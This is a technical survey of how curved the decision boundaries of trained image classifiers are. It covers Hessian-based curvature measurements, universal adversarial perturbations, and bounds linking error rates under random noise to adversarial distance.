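All these tests used convolutional networks. There appears to be no published measurement of β on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, or on other recent models. In 2026, *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* measured distances within subspaces, but it used ResNets and built the subspaces from adversarial directions.

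Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) varied d instead of m. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, they reduced high-resolution photographs to several smaller sizes and attacked several network architectures at each size. The distortion needed for a given success rate fell as the resolution increased. Changing the resolution also changes the network's boundary, and the attacks could use every dimension, so this result concerns the size of r∗, not its ratio to the semi-random distance.

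## How curved are the boundaries of trained networks?

The measured ratios fit the flat-boundary prediction, but a boundary can produce such ratios without having a low global curvature κ. Several groups have therefore tried to examine the curvature directly by drawing two-dimensional slices through the boundary, computing curvature from the derivatives of the scores, or estimating it from the predicted labels alone.

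### Curvature from the gradient and the Hessian

For an image of class i and a rival class j, let F = f_j − f_i be the score for class j minus the score for class i, so that F is negative at the image and zero on the boundary between the two classes. At the boundary point nearest the image, the gradient ∇F is perpendicular to the boundary and points away from the image. The Hessian H is the d × d matrix of second derivatives of F, and vᵀHv is the rate at which the slope of F changes along a unit vector v.

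Now move a distance t from that point along a tangent direction v. The gradient contributes nothing, so F changes by about ½t²vᵀHv. If this is positive, the new point already belongs to the rival class, and the boundary has moved towards the image by about ½t²vᵀHv/‖∇F‖. A circle of curvature k departs from its tangent by ½kt², so the curvature of the boundary along v is

k(v) = vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖.

The curvature k is positive when the boundary bends towards the image and negative when it bends away. The principal curvatures k₁, …, k_{d−1} are the values of k along the d − 1 mutually perpendicular tangent directions of extreme bending, and their average is the mean curvature. For CIFAR-10 images, each boundary point has 3,071 principal curvatures.

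For random noise, the mean curvature matters more than the largest one. A random tangent direction is a mixture of all the principal directions, and its expected curvature is the mean. For a perturbation sought in m random dimensions, the relative error of the flat-boundary prediction is therefore about

r∗ (k₁ + … + k_{d−1}) / (2m),

where the theorem's estimate has κ in place of every k. One direction with a radius of curvature of 10 r∗ changes the distance along a random line (m = 1) by only about 5%. But if twenty such directions all bend away from the image, the estimate reaches 100%, and a typical random line misses the boundary altogether. With m = 31, one per cent of the dimensions on CIFAR-10, even twenty directions bending the same way change the distance by only about 3%. So the curved directions don't have to be rare for the semi-random prediction to work, but for purely random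 noise they have to be very rare or balance each other.

### Why nobody has measured κ

κ depends on the whole boundary, including narrow gaps between two sheets of it, which derivatives at a single point cannot detect. Fawzi and colleagues judged in 2016 that κ was difficult to approximate in high dimensions, and chose to draw slices instead. There still appears to be no published value for a trained network.

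For most networks, the strict value of κ is infinite. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs on unchanged, so the scores are exactly linear wherever the same units are active. In each such region, the boundary between two classes is a piece of a hyperplane, and the pieces join at kinks. The Hessian is zero on the pieces and undefined at the kinks, so the curvature formula gives zero almost everywhere, which is no more informative than the infinite κ. For example, κ is infinite even if two pieces meet at an angle of only 0.1°, but the boundary then drifts from its tangent by less than 0.02 r∗ over a sideways distance of 10 r∗, which has practically no effect on robustness to noise.

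One way around this is to compare the gradient at two points a small distance apart and divide the difference by that distance. This gives an average bend over the kinks between the points, and it depends on the distance chosen. According to *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, by Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, Moosavi-Dezfooli's group handled ReLU networks this way. Paiton and colleagues instead trained networks with ELU, a smooth substitute for ReLU, with little effect on accuracy. They call ELU twice differentiable, although its second derivative jumps at zero. The second derivative stays finite, so the boundary has no kinks and its curvature is defined almost everywhere.

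### Slices through the boundary

In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues plotted slices of the decision boundaries of three classifiers, each around one random test image. Each slice is the plane through the image spanned by its adversarial perturbation and one random direction. In all three slices, the boundary is nearly straight except where the boundaries with two different rival classes meet. These junctions are consistent with the theory, which limits only how much the boundary between any two classes curves.

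They then used the curvature of the curves in one slice in place of κ, which they acknowledged is a different quantity, and found that their theorem's condition held for subspaces with about d/1,000 dimensions. For a 224 × 224 colour image, that is about 150 random dimensions, and the condition requires a radius of curvature of at least about 7,000 r∗ (at δ = 0.05). Purely random noise moves 388 r∗ sideways, and a curve of that radius could still drift by 11 r∗ over that distance.

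The difference can be large. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows four slices near one image on the same network. The boundary is highly curved in two slices, flat in another, and very far away in the fourth, which is spanned by two random directions. A slice along a random direction shows roughly the mean curvature. If 200 of the 3,071 principal curvatures on CIFAR-10 had some value k and the rest were zero, such a slice would on average show a curvature of about k/15. Such slices are poor evidence about κ, but they do show the curvature in the directions of random noise. Three images are too few to establish how typical that curvature is.

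### Most directions are nearly flat

Two years later, in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) computed all the principal curvatures for two small convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN, at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On both networks, the great majority of the curvatures were close to zero. Among the rest, negative values clearly outnumbered positive ones.

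This flatness is not a general property of deep networks. In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) studied networks with random weights and found a regime in which the curvature of the networks' functions grows exponentially with depth.

The strongly curved directions were partly shared between images, so Fawzi and colleagues collected 200 of them into one subspace and measured how much of various perturbations lies inside it. For random noise, the projection onto the subspace was 0.25 times as long as the whole perturbation, the ratio expected from the dimensions alone, √(200/3,072). For adversarial perturbations, the ratio was 0.64 on LeNet and 0.60 on NiN, so about 40% of their squared length lies in 6.5% of the dimensions. For the difference between two images, the ratio was only 0.10 on LeNet and 0.09 on NiN, less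 than for random noise.

LeNet was also far more sensitive to noise inside this subspace than to noise perpendicular to it. Fawzi and colleagues connect this with curvature, but a flat boundary would behave similarly. Judging by the perturbations, about 41% of the squared length of the boundary's normal lies in the subspace. By the formula for correlated Gaussian noise, noise inside the subspace should then be about three times as effective as noise of the same length perpendicular to it, even if the boundary is flat. The test establishes that the curved directions are also the sensitive ones, but not how much of the sensitivity comes from the curvature.

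### The excess of negative curvature

The asymmetry was consistent in an earlier version of the study, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017). The mean curvature had one sign for 97% of unperturbed images on LeNet and 94% on NiN, and the opposite sign for 96% and 93% of adversarially perturbed images. The paper's text describes the boundary near natural images as negatively curved, but its table gives a positive sign. Subtracting the two scores in the other order reverses the sign, which would explain the discrepancy.

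The two pairs of percentages are hardly independent, because a small adversarial perturbation moves the image just across the boundary, and a boundary that bends away from the original image bends towards the perturbed one. Fawzi and colleagues used this reversal to detect adversarial images. Computing every principal curvature is impractical on ImageNet, so they averaged vᵀHv over random vectors v and all rival classes, after projecting onto the tangent space and dividing by ‖∇F‖. They evaluated this average at the image instead of searching for the nearest boundary point. With the best threshold, the detector's accuracy exceeded 95% on GoogLeNet. The detector also recovered the original label of 92% of perturbed images on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19, so the asymmetry also occurs in larger networks and with larger images.

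Detection became less accurate when they multiplied the perturbations by 2 or 5, which they attribute to the method's reliance on local geometry. Curvature findings near the boundary may therefore not hold at the distances relevant to random noise. The sign of the curvature was already harder to determine a few r∗ beyond the boundary, while purely random noise needs a magnitude of about 55 r∗ on CIFAR-10 and 388 r∗ on ImageNet to reach the boundary.

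Another experiment from the 2018 study also suggests that class regions do not curve outwards everywhere. If they did, each region would be convex, and any mixture of images from one region would stay in it. On three ImageNet networks, a random mixture of two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually did not. The regions are still not fragmented. On CaffeNet, the researchers tested 1,000 pairs of inputs with the same label in each of three settings. For every pair, they found a path that stayed inside the region, as far as closely spaced checks could tell, and these paths were on average only 0.01% longer than a straight line.

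### Curvature along adversarial directions

The most detailed measurements come from Paiton and colleagues (2026). They tested ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10, each with ordinary training and with adversarial training at a perturbation size of 0.5. For each of 100 test images, ten from each class, an optimiser searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label. It then searched for the shortest one perpendicular to the first, then the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on up to 50 directions. All perturbed images had to stay within the valid range of pixel values.

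The table shows the share of the 100 images whose label changed within a given length along the first and tenth of these directions. The shares follow from the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report for the ResNet-50 models.

| Length | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
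| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

The median distance to the boundary, found by interpolation, rises from about 0.11 along the first direction to 0.17 along the tenth for the ordinary network, and from about 0.8 to 1.5 for the adversarially trained one. If there were a single flat boundary, the tenth direction would never reach it, because that direction is perpendicular to the first and would run parallel to the boundary. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so each image has nine pairwise boundaries. If all nine were flat and the optimiser were exact, the search would end after at most nine directions, but it found 50 for every image.

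One possible reason is that the boundary bends. If it curves around the image and meets a perpendicular direction at 2 r∗, its radius of curvature in that plane is about 2.5 r∗, which makes the boundary hundreds of times more sharply curved than the theorem allows. Another possible reason is that the search is inexact. If the optimiser's first direction is not quite perpendicular to the boundary, later directions can still contain part of the normal, and the limits on pixel values can also push the solutions off the normal. The distances alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

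Paiton and colleagues also drew 100 random directions inside each subspace. The distance to the boundary rose smoothly but less than proportionally with the number of dimensions, mostly over the first few. They conclude that adversarial examples fill large continuous regions instead of isolated pockets. This growth doesn't establish whether the boundary is curved, because a flat boundary would give distances proportional to √n in an adversarial subspace of n dimensions, which also grow less than proportionally. They counted only crossings at valid pixel values, which occurred in as few as 40% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. The excluded crossings are probably farther away on average, so the true growth may be faster.

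They measured curvature at the boundary points along ten adversarial directions for each of 50 of the images. The boundary had both positive and negative principal curvatures at every point. On the ordinarily trained network, the mean curvature tended to be negative, which agrees with the 2018 finding on a much deeper network. The boundary was more curved at these adversarial points than at points between two test images.

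They then measured curvature within subspaces and found it notably larger in the subspace of adversarial directions than in random subspaces. Some of this difference is inevitable, because a random subspace averages over thousands of nearly flat directions, which makes any unevenly curved boundary look flatter. But the result also shows that adversarial directions coincide with the curved ones, which matches the projections measured on LeNet and NiN.

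A smaller check on WideResNet-70-16, with ten images and eight directions each, gave similar curvature profiles. On MNIST the results were broadly consistent and varied little over five training runs. However, more than 95% of the MNIST images yielded fewer than 30 directions, because the boundary often lies outside the valid pixel range.

### What adversarial training changes

In these experiments, training method affected boundary curvature more than architecture did. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a flatter boundary than the ordinary network, both between test images and near adversarial examples, and the difference was larger close to the images. The difference was smaller in random subspaces, where the ordinary network's boundary was already fairly flat.

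The theorem's condition limits the product of curvature and distance, so a flatter boundary doesn't necessarily satisfy it more easily if the boundary is also farther away. Adversarial training raised the median distance along the first direction from about 0.11 to about 0.8, so the curvature would have to fall more than sevenfold for the product to shrink. Paiton and colleagues compare curvatures but not these products, so their results don't show whether random noise follows the √d relation more closely after adversarial training.

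### Are the earlier curvature formulas wrong?

Paiton and colleagues also claim that earlier researchers used incorrect formulas. If this claim were right, the 2018 results would be in doubt. They tested the formulas on spheres of radius r, where every principal curvature should be 1/r, and reported the average error over all the values each formula returned.

One of the formulas comes from Poole and colleagues' 2016 work. It projects the Hessian onto the tangent and divides by the length of the gradient:

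PHP / ‖∇F‖, where P = I − uuᵀ and u = ∇F/‖∇F‖.

This d × d matrix has d eigenvalues, but the boundary has only d − 1 principal curvatures. On a sphere of radius r, d − 1 of the eigenvalues are exactly 1/r, and the other is zero because the projection removes the gradient direction. Treating that zero as an incorrect estimate of 1/r gives an average error of 1/(dr), exactly the error Paiton and colleagues report in all nine of their tests. In two dimensions with r = 0.1, the error is 5.

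The formula is therefore correct as long as the user discards the eigenvalue that belongs to the gradient. On CIFAR-10, keeping it would change the mean curvature by one part in 3,072. In their appendix, Paiton and colleagues reach the same expression, the Hessian restricted to tangent directions and divided by the length of the gradient, as a step in deriving their own method. They report that the formula also fails on a hyperboloid, but that test multiplies all the curvatures together, so a single extra zero makes the product zero even if the other curvatures are accurate.

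Their objection to a formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 doctoral thesis has more substance. It has the same form, but its projection is P = I − ∇F∇Fᵀ, without scaling the gradient to unit length. This matrix still leaves tangent directions unchanged, so those d − 1 curvatures come out exactly right. Along the gradient, however, it no longer gives zero. On a sphere it gives

(1 − ‖∇F‖²)² / r.

This value depends on the scale of the scores, so doubling every score changes it without moving the boundary. The errors Paiton and colleagues report fit a single false eigenvalue of this kind, with ‖∇F‖² = 4dr². For a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, nine eigenvalues equal 1 and the tenth is 1,521, so the average error is 152.

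Fawzi and colleagues printed the same unscaled projection in 2018 but described it as the projection onto the tangent space. This may be only a notation error. If their code also used the unscaled projection, just one value in 3,072 would be false, so the finding that most directions are flat would still hold. The sign of the mean curvature would be less certain, because one enormous value could determine it. Paiton and colleagues found a negative sign with their own method, which independently supports the asymmetry whatever the earlier code did.

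### Estimating curvature from labels alone

Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, estimated curvature during an attack that observes only a network's predicted label, not its scores or gradients. At each step, the attack has one point on the boundary and finds another in a plane through the image. The method assumes that the boundary between the two points is an arc of a circle. It searches along the curve formed by the closest points of all the circles that would fit. The position where the label changes gives the radius.

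The calculation measures lengths in units of the current distance from the image, so it gives curvature times distance, the same kind of quantity that appears in the theorem. Sun reports logarithms, which the table converts into the radius of curvature divided by the distance. The measurements cover one architecture, WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, at boundary points whose distance from the image is between 1 and 2.

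| Adversarial training | Accuracy under attack | Radius ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.9 |
| Limit on Euclidean length | 66% | 5.8 |
| Limit on Euclidean length | 79% | 28 |
| Limit on Euclidean length | 84% | 23 |
| Limit on largest change | 55% | 6.7 |
| Limit on largest change | 57% | 5.2 |
| Limit on largest change | 60% | 5.5 |
| Limit on largest change | 68% | 21 |

The ordinary classifier has the most curved boundary, and the three classifiers with the flattest boundaries all have high accuracy under attack. Among the robust classifiers, the order by curvature matches the order by robustness only roughly, although Sun says that curvature tracks the exact level of robustness. On ImageNet, the ratio at distances of 30 to 40 was about 0.04 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and between 0.4 and 0.9 for three adversarially trained ones. Three networks trained to withstand common corruptions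 such as blur and noise had ratios of about 0.06, close to the ordinary network's.

Comparing classifiers at equal distances may exaggerate the gap. A distance of 1.5 is more than ten times the distance to the nearest boundary point for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but perhaps only twice that distance for a robust one, and the estimated product rises with distance. At distances below 1, the ordinary classifier's ratio was 5.3, about the same as for four of the seven robust classifiers at distances between 1 and 2.

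The estimates also depend on the attack settings. In one of Sun's control experiments, the curvature of the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier at distances from 1 to 2 was at least eight times the value used for the table. Most measurements come from attacks aimed at a chosen class. The region of that class can border many other classes, so some of the apparent curvature may come from corners that the theory excludes. When any wrong label counted as a success, the boundary was flatter, yet the attack progressed faster. Sun therefore warns against treating high curvature as the direct cause of a successful attack.

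### Which assumptions the measurements support

The 2016 theorem assumes a small κ, but most of the evidence suggests that trained networks don't meet this assumption. For a subspace with one per cent of CIFAR-10's dimensions and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires a radius of curvature of at least about 1,200 r∗ in every direction at every boundary point. A single sharply curved direction violates this condition. The adversarial subspaces and the label-based estimates both suggest radii far below the required minimum. Both kinds of evidence have weaknesses, but the √(d/m) prediction probably succeeds on ordinary networks for some reason other than the theorem's curvature condition.

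It more plausibly comes from the low mean curvature that random directions encounter. Most principal curvatures on LeNet and NiN are near zero, and ResNet-50's boundary is flatter in random subspaces, which supports this explanation. The sign of the curvature is also consistent with it. LeNet's semi-random ratios on CIFAR-10 were slightly higher than a hyperplane's, as they would be for a spherical boundary of radius 850 r∗ that bends away from the image, and the derivatives independently show that LeNet's boundary tends to bend away.

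With the same sphere, the flat model would fail badly for a single random direction, because fewer than one random line in a hundred would hit the sphere. Whether this happens depends on whether the bending at the nearest point continues for another 55 r∗, which cannot be determined from derivatives at that point. Franceschi and colleagues proposed a condition in 2018 that concerns this range: the boundary stays between two parallel hyperplanes.

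*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) provides the best support for flatness at long range. It reports that moving an image along directions of near-zero curvature leaves the scores of all classes practically unchanged over a wide range of distances. The boundary is flat in those directions because the network barely responds to them, and random noise consists mostly of such directions. Flatness explains less about perturbations confined to the curved directions. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) found that a flat model could not fully explain why one fixed perturbation changes the labels of most images.

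## What happens when boundaries near many images bend in the same directions?

The √(d/m) relation applies to subspaces chosen independently of the classifier. On average, such a subspace contains only m/d of the squared length of a boundary normal n, the unit vector from an image towards the nearest point on the boundary. A deliberately chosen subspace of the same size could contain almost all of n. If one subspace did this for many images, random noise from it would be far more damaging than random noise from the whole space.

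*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) introduced an algorithm that builds a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern that changes a network's labels for most images, including images the algorithm never used. Random noise of the same length changed only 10% of labels. To explain the difference, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues analysed a flat and a curved model of the decision boundary in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), later published as *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations*.

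### Flat boundaries with similar normals

In the flat model, the boundary near each image is a hyperplane at distance r∗ with unit normal n, and the normals of nearly all images lie close to one subspace S of dimension m. A random unit vector in S has a component along n of about 1/√m, compared with about 1/√d for a random unit vector in the whole d-dimensional space. The typical distance to the boundary along a random direction therefore falls from about √d r∗ to about √m r∗ when the direction is drawn from S.

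For a shared subspace of 100 dimensions in a space of 150,528, these factors are 10 and 388, so noise from S can be 39 times shorter than noise from the whole space. The median distance to the boundary along a random line is 14.8 r∗ in S and 575 r∗ in the whole space.

The theorem allows for normals that lie only partly in S. If the projection of n onto S has a length of at least 1 − ξ for almost every image, there is a vector v with

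‖v‖ ≤ √(em) r∗ / (δ(1 − ξ))

such that adding either v or −v changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of the images. Here e is 2.718, and all images are assumed to have the same r∗. With m = 100, ξ = 0 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 165 r∗. The exact distribution gives 80 r∗.

The proof uses a random vector v of that length in S. For each image, the probability that v or −v crosses the boundary is at least 1 − δ. The order of averaging over images and vectors doesn't matter, so the average vector succeeds on at least a share 1 − δ of the images, and at least one vector does at least that well. By Markov's inequality, at least half of the vectors fail on no more than a share 2δ of the images. Drawing random vectors from S is therefore a simple way to find universal perturbations.

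A linear classifier with L classes always has such a subspace, because the normals to its decision boundaries are differences between L weight vectors and span at most L − 1 dimensions. With 1,000 classes, the factor is at most √999 ≈ 32, even if each input has 150,528 dimensions.

The choice between v and −v is a limitation because, if v crosses a flat boundary, −v moves away from it. A single random vector therefore changes the label of fewer than half of the images on average. Only competing classes on other sides of an image could raise this share.

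### Boundaries that curve around many images

The curved model removes this limitation. If the boundary bends towards the image along v, moving far enough along either v or −v crosses it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues assume that for most directions v in S, the boundary's cross-section in the plane of n and v stays inside a disc that touches the boundary at the point nearest the image. The normals no longer have to lie in S.

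With lengths in units of r∗ and a curvature of at least k, their bound on the universal perturbation is

‖v‖ ≤ √(2 ln(2/δ)/m) / k + 1/√k,

and v changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ − β of the images, where β is the share of directions in S that may violate the curvature condition. The paper describes the disc as having radius 1/k. Its quadratic formula omits the factor ½ from the Taylor expansion, however, so a disc of radius R actually corresponds to k = 1/(2R).

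With this correction, the second term is √(2R), the same limit as for an image inside a ball. This term is roughly the distance to the boundary for a perturbation at right angles to n. The first term accounts for vectors that point partly away from the nearest boundary point and so must be longer to reach the boundary. In a larger subspace, a random vector's component along n is smaller, so the first term shrinks. The proof again averages over random vectors in S, using the fact that this component is rarely much larger than 1/√m.

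Suppose that S has 100 dimensions and R is 50 r∗. A perturbation at right angles to n reaches the boundary at about 10 r∗. For an image whose normal lies in S, 90% of random vectors of length 18 r∗ change the label, without choosing the sign of each vector. The theorem's limit at δ = 0.1 and β = 0 is 34 r∗.

Neither bound depends on d. As m increases, the flat bound grows as √m, while the curved bound falls towards √(2R). But the added directions are usually less curved, which increases R, so a larger subspace isn't necessarily more dangerous.

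### How well random vectors from these subspaces work

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for a shared curved subspace of LeNet on CIFAR-10 by locating the boundary point nearest to each of 100 training images. They computed the Hessian at each point, projected it onto the tangent space and averaged over the images. The subspace is spanned by the m eigenvectors of this average with the largest positive eigenvalues. Averaging favours directions along which the boundary bends the same way near many images, since curvatures of opposite sign cancel. For small m, the average curvature within the subspace was strongly positive on 1,000 validation images.

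They then drew random vectors from the subspace, each one fifth as long as ordinary random noise must be to change most labels. For small m, these vectors changed the labels of nearly 85% of unseen images. The original algorithm does about as well but needs at least 2,000 training images instead of 100.

The doctoral thesis *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks* (Moosavi Dezfooli, 2019) compares this with random vectors from a subspace built from the normals, and adds results for CaffeNet on ImageNet. The CaffeNet perturbations all have a length of 2,000 on the 0–255 brightness scale, or about 5 brightness levels per entry.

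| Fixed perturbation | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | CaffeNet, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random, whole space | not reported | 10% |
| Random, subspace of normals | 65% at best | 38% |
| Shared curved directions | about 85% | 67.2% |
| Original algorithm | similar to 85% | 85.4% |

The 38% is close to what a flat boundary would give. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018), Jetley, Lord and Torr measured an average DeepFool perturbation of 64 on AlexNet, a close relative of CaffeNet. A length of 2,000 is about 31 times that. If a flat boundary's normal lay entirely in the 100-dimensional subspace, a random vector of this length from the subspace would cross the boundary 37% of the time. The match is partly luck, since r∗ varies between images and the normals don't lie entirely in the subspace.

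The other CaffeNet figures are harder to compare. The 67.2% comes from the single most curved shared direction, which Moosavi Dezfooli estimated from 200 images because the full Hessian was too large to handle. The 38% comes from a random mixture of 100 normal directions, so a fairer test would use the single strongest normal direction. The 85.4% comes from an optimised perturbation, and the fact that it beats a random one doesn't by itself show that the boundary is curved.

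The LeNet comparison is better because both figures come from random vectors. But the two subspaces probably overlap, since LeNet's shared curved directions also contain a large part of its adversarial perturbations. Noise from those directions would be unusually effective even if the boundary were flat, so curvature probably doesn't cause the whole effect.

Cross-sections provide separate evidence that the boundary bends strongly towards the image along universal perturbations, even though the original algorithm for finding them does not use curvature. Moosavi Dezfooli shows this for LeNet, CaffeNet and two deeper networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-152. Cross-sections along random directions were comparatively flat.

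A shared subspace also explains why retraining a network on a few universal perturbations barely helps. Random vectors from the subspace are nearly perpendicular, with cosines below 0.1, so a network can become robust to some and remain vulnerable to the rest. The most curved directions of LeNet and NiN were closely aligned, and VGG-16's boundary usually curved positively along a direction computed on CaffeNet. This would explain why universal perturbations often transfer between networks.

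### The same directions carry the classification

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that a robust classifier should suppress the shared curved directions. Jetley, Lord and Torr tested what a network would lose by suppressing them. For each class, they averaged the Hessians at boundary points between that class and its neighbours, then moved images along the resulting directions and tracked the class scores.

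Adding or subtracting a pattern along a positively curved direction raised the score of the associated class. On a NiN network, for example, adding faint diamond-shaped stripes to a picture of a deer made the network classify it as a frog, and the same pattern had this effect on most other images. Changes along negatively curved directions pushed images out of the class. The curve of class score against pattern strength had nearly the same shape for every image and differed mainly in height, so the network added up the contributions of such patterns almost independently of the rest of the picture.

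The symmetry supports the curved model, because perturbations of only one sign would cross a flat boundary. Jetley and colleagues suggest that networks learn this symmetry because contrast is often irrelevant in natural images. For example, a bird against a blue sky is a bird whether it is black or white. The association with particular classes also explains an earlier observation that universal perturbations send most images to a few "dominant" labels.

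They then projected the images onto a limited number of directions per class and measured the network's accuracy. In many cases, a relatively small number of the most curved directions gave most of the final accuracy, and it hardly mattered whether the curvature was positive or negative. The flattest directions contributed little. Training and test accuracy were almost equal along the most curved directions, so the vulnerability is not overfitting in the usual sense. Perturbations from DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method and the universal algorithm were concentrated in the same directions. When confined to a subspace, DeepFool found short perturbations only if the subspace contained directions the network used to classify.

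Removing these directions should therefore reduce accuracy without making the network safe. To test this, they removed fine detail from 2,000 ImageNet images by shrinking and re-enlarging them before passing them to AlexNet. The table shows how often DeepFool perturbations computed for the original network still changed the label, both at their original length and after lengthening.

| Reduced width | Accuracy | Original length | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times |
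|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 pixels (unchanged) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 pixels | 55.80% | 32.75% | 77.25% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 100 pixels | 48.10% | 41.65% | 49.25% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

Resizing the inputs defends well only against the original perturbations. Perturbations ten times as long restore most of the attack's success, though they are still only about 1.5–2% as long as the images. An attack designed for the resized inputs was as effective as before without the extra length.

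This result concerns a trained network whose responses stay fixed. Retraining can change which patterns the network relies on. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a boundary much farther from the images than the ordinary network's, and its accuracy was 90.83%, compared with 95.25% for the ordinary network. Adversarial training lowered accuracy, but by much less than if the network had lost its main features and learned no replacements.

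### Is curvature the cause?

Jetley and colleagues found nearly the same directions without second derivatives, by extracting the main components of a collection of DeepFool perturbations. A network that responds strongly to a pattern tends to have both a large gradient and a large second derivative along it, so the curved directions may be dangerous mainly because the network is sensitive to them. Their curvature method also omits the projection onto the boundary's tangent, so it partly measures how the scores bend along the normal rather than how the boundary curves.

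The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes another explanation, in which a universal perturbation is a stronger feature than the image it is added to. The network's scores for the perturbed image correlate strongly with its scores for the perturbation and only weakly with those for the clean image. This explanation doesn't involve curvature, but it is compatible with the curved model, since a feature that raises a class score in both directions also bends the boundary. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* notes that a curved boundary is not necessarily easier to attack than a flat one, because only the distance to the boundary matters.

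### Positive directions and a negative mean

The theory for curved boundaries requires the boundary to bend towards the images in only a few directions. This is compatible with measurements on LeNet, NiN and ResNet-50, which found that the boundary's mean curvature near images is usually negative, because that mean covers thousands of directions.

Suppose that 20 of the 3,071 principal curvatures on CIFAR-10 are positive with a radius of 50 r∗, 200 are negative with a radius of 250 r∗, and the rest are zero. The positive curvatures add up to 0.4/r∗ and the negative ones to −0.8/r∗, so the mean is negative. By the earlier estimate, the distance to the boundary along a typical random line would be about 20% longer than if the boundary were flat. A perturbation that combines only the 20 positive directions would still cross the boundary at a length of about 10 r∗, whether it is added or subtracted.

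The class-specific patterns may explain why both signs of curvature occur. The boundary between an image's class i and a rival class j depends on f_j − f_i. A pattern that raises f_j whether added or subtracted bends the boundary towards the image, and one that raises f_i either way bends it away. Every image should then have some directions of each kind, and Paiton and colleagues found both signs at every boundary point they measured on ResNet-50.

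Their other results fit the 2017 theory less well. In the subspaces of each image's closest adversarial directions, the ordinarily trained network's boundary also tended to have negative mean curvature. So the boundary can be very close to an image in several directions without bending towards it on average. This doesn't contradict the theory, because they chose the directions separately for each image and did not test whether different images share them.

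The only published version of the full experiment, with random vectors from a shared curved subspace, used LeNet, a small network with 78.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. No one appears to have repeated it on vision transformers or adversarially trained networks. Even on LeNet, the researchers measured curvature only at the nearest boundary point, whereas the theorem requires the boundary to keep bending for the whole length of the universal perturbation.

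## What do errors under random noise reveal about the adversarial distance?

Measuring curvature requires computing derivatives at particular points, and the result describes the boundary only near those points. Counting how often random noise changes a label requires only the predicted labels, and it probes the boundary at the distances the noise covers. If the boundary is flat, the count is enough to calculate the adversarial distance. If its shape is unknown, the count still gives an upper bound on the distance from noisy copies of an image to an error, but not on the distance from the clean image.

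### From an error rate to a distance

If the boundary near an image is a hyperplane at distance r∗, Gaussian noise crosses it when the component along the normal exceeds r∗. With a standard deviation of σ in every entry, this component also has standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The share μ of noisy copies with a changed label is therefore

μ = Φ(−r∗/σ), which gives r∗ = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

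where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and r∗ is about 0.23.

The formula does not include the number of dimensions, but the noise gets longer as that number grows. With σ = 0.1, the noise is about 5.5 long on a CIFAR-10 image and 39 on a 224 × 224 colour image. If 1% of perturbations of length 39 change the label, a perturbation 167 times shorter can change it too.

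The calculated distance grows very slowly as the error rate falls. At σ = 0.1, an error rate of 0.1% gives a distance of 0.31, and one error in a million gives 0.48. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that even at σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the distance to exceed 5. They argue that adversarial examples should not be surprising, because the examples are about as close as they would be for a linear model with the same error rate under noise.

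### A bound for boundaries of any shape

Ford and colleagues also use a result that assumes nothing about the boundary, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Let E be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, where the correct label of a noisy copy is the label of the clean image. Let μ, below one half, be the share of noisy copies that fall in E. Now thicken E by adding every point within a distance ε of it. The thickened set contains at least a share

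Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ)

of the noisy copies, with equality if E is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a hyperplane.

The isoperimetric inequality takes its name from an older problem about perimeters. Of all plane regions with a given area, a disc has the shortest perimeter, so it gains the least area when its edge moves outwards by a small fixed distance. Under a Gaussian distribution, half-spaces have the least surface for a given probability. Errors scattered over many pockets have more surface than a half-space with the same probability, so more of the noisy copies lie close to them.

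The share of noisy copies guaranteed to lie within ε of an error reaches one half when ε = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ). The median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is therefore at most this value, which is the same expression as for a flat boundary. If σ = 0.1 and the classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies (μ = 0.01), at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error.

This bound applies to the noisy copies, and the clean image can be much farther from an error. Suppose a classifier is right everywhere within a distance of 38.96 from a 224 × 224 image and wrong everywhere beyond. Noise with σ = 0.1 has an average length of 38.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so it causes an error 1% of the time. The median noisy copy is 0.16 from an error, which satisfies the bound, but the clean image is about 39 from one.

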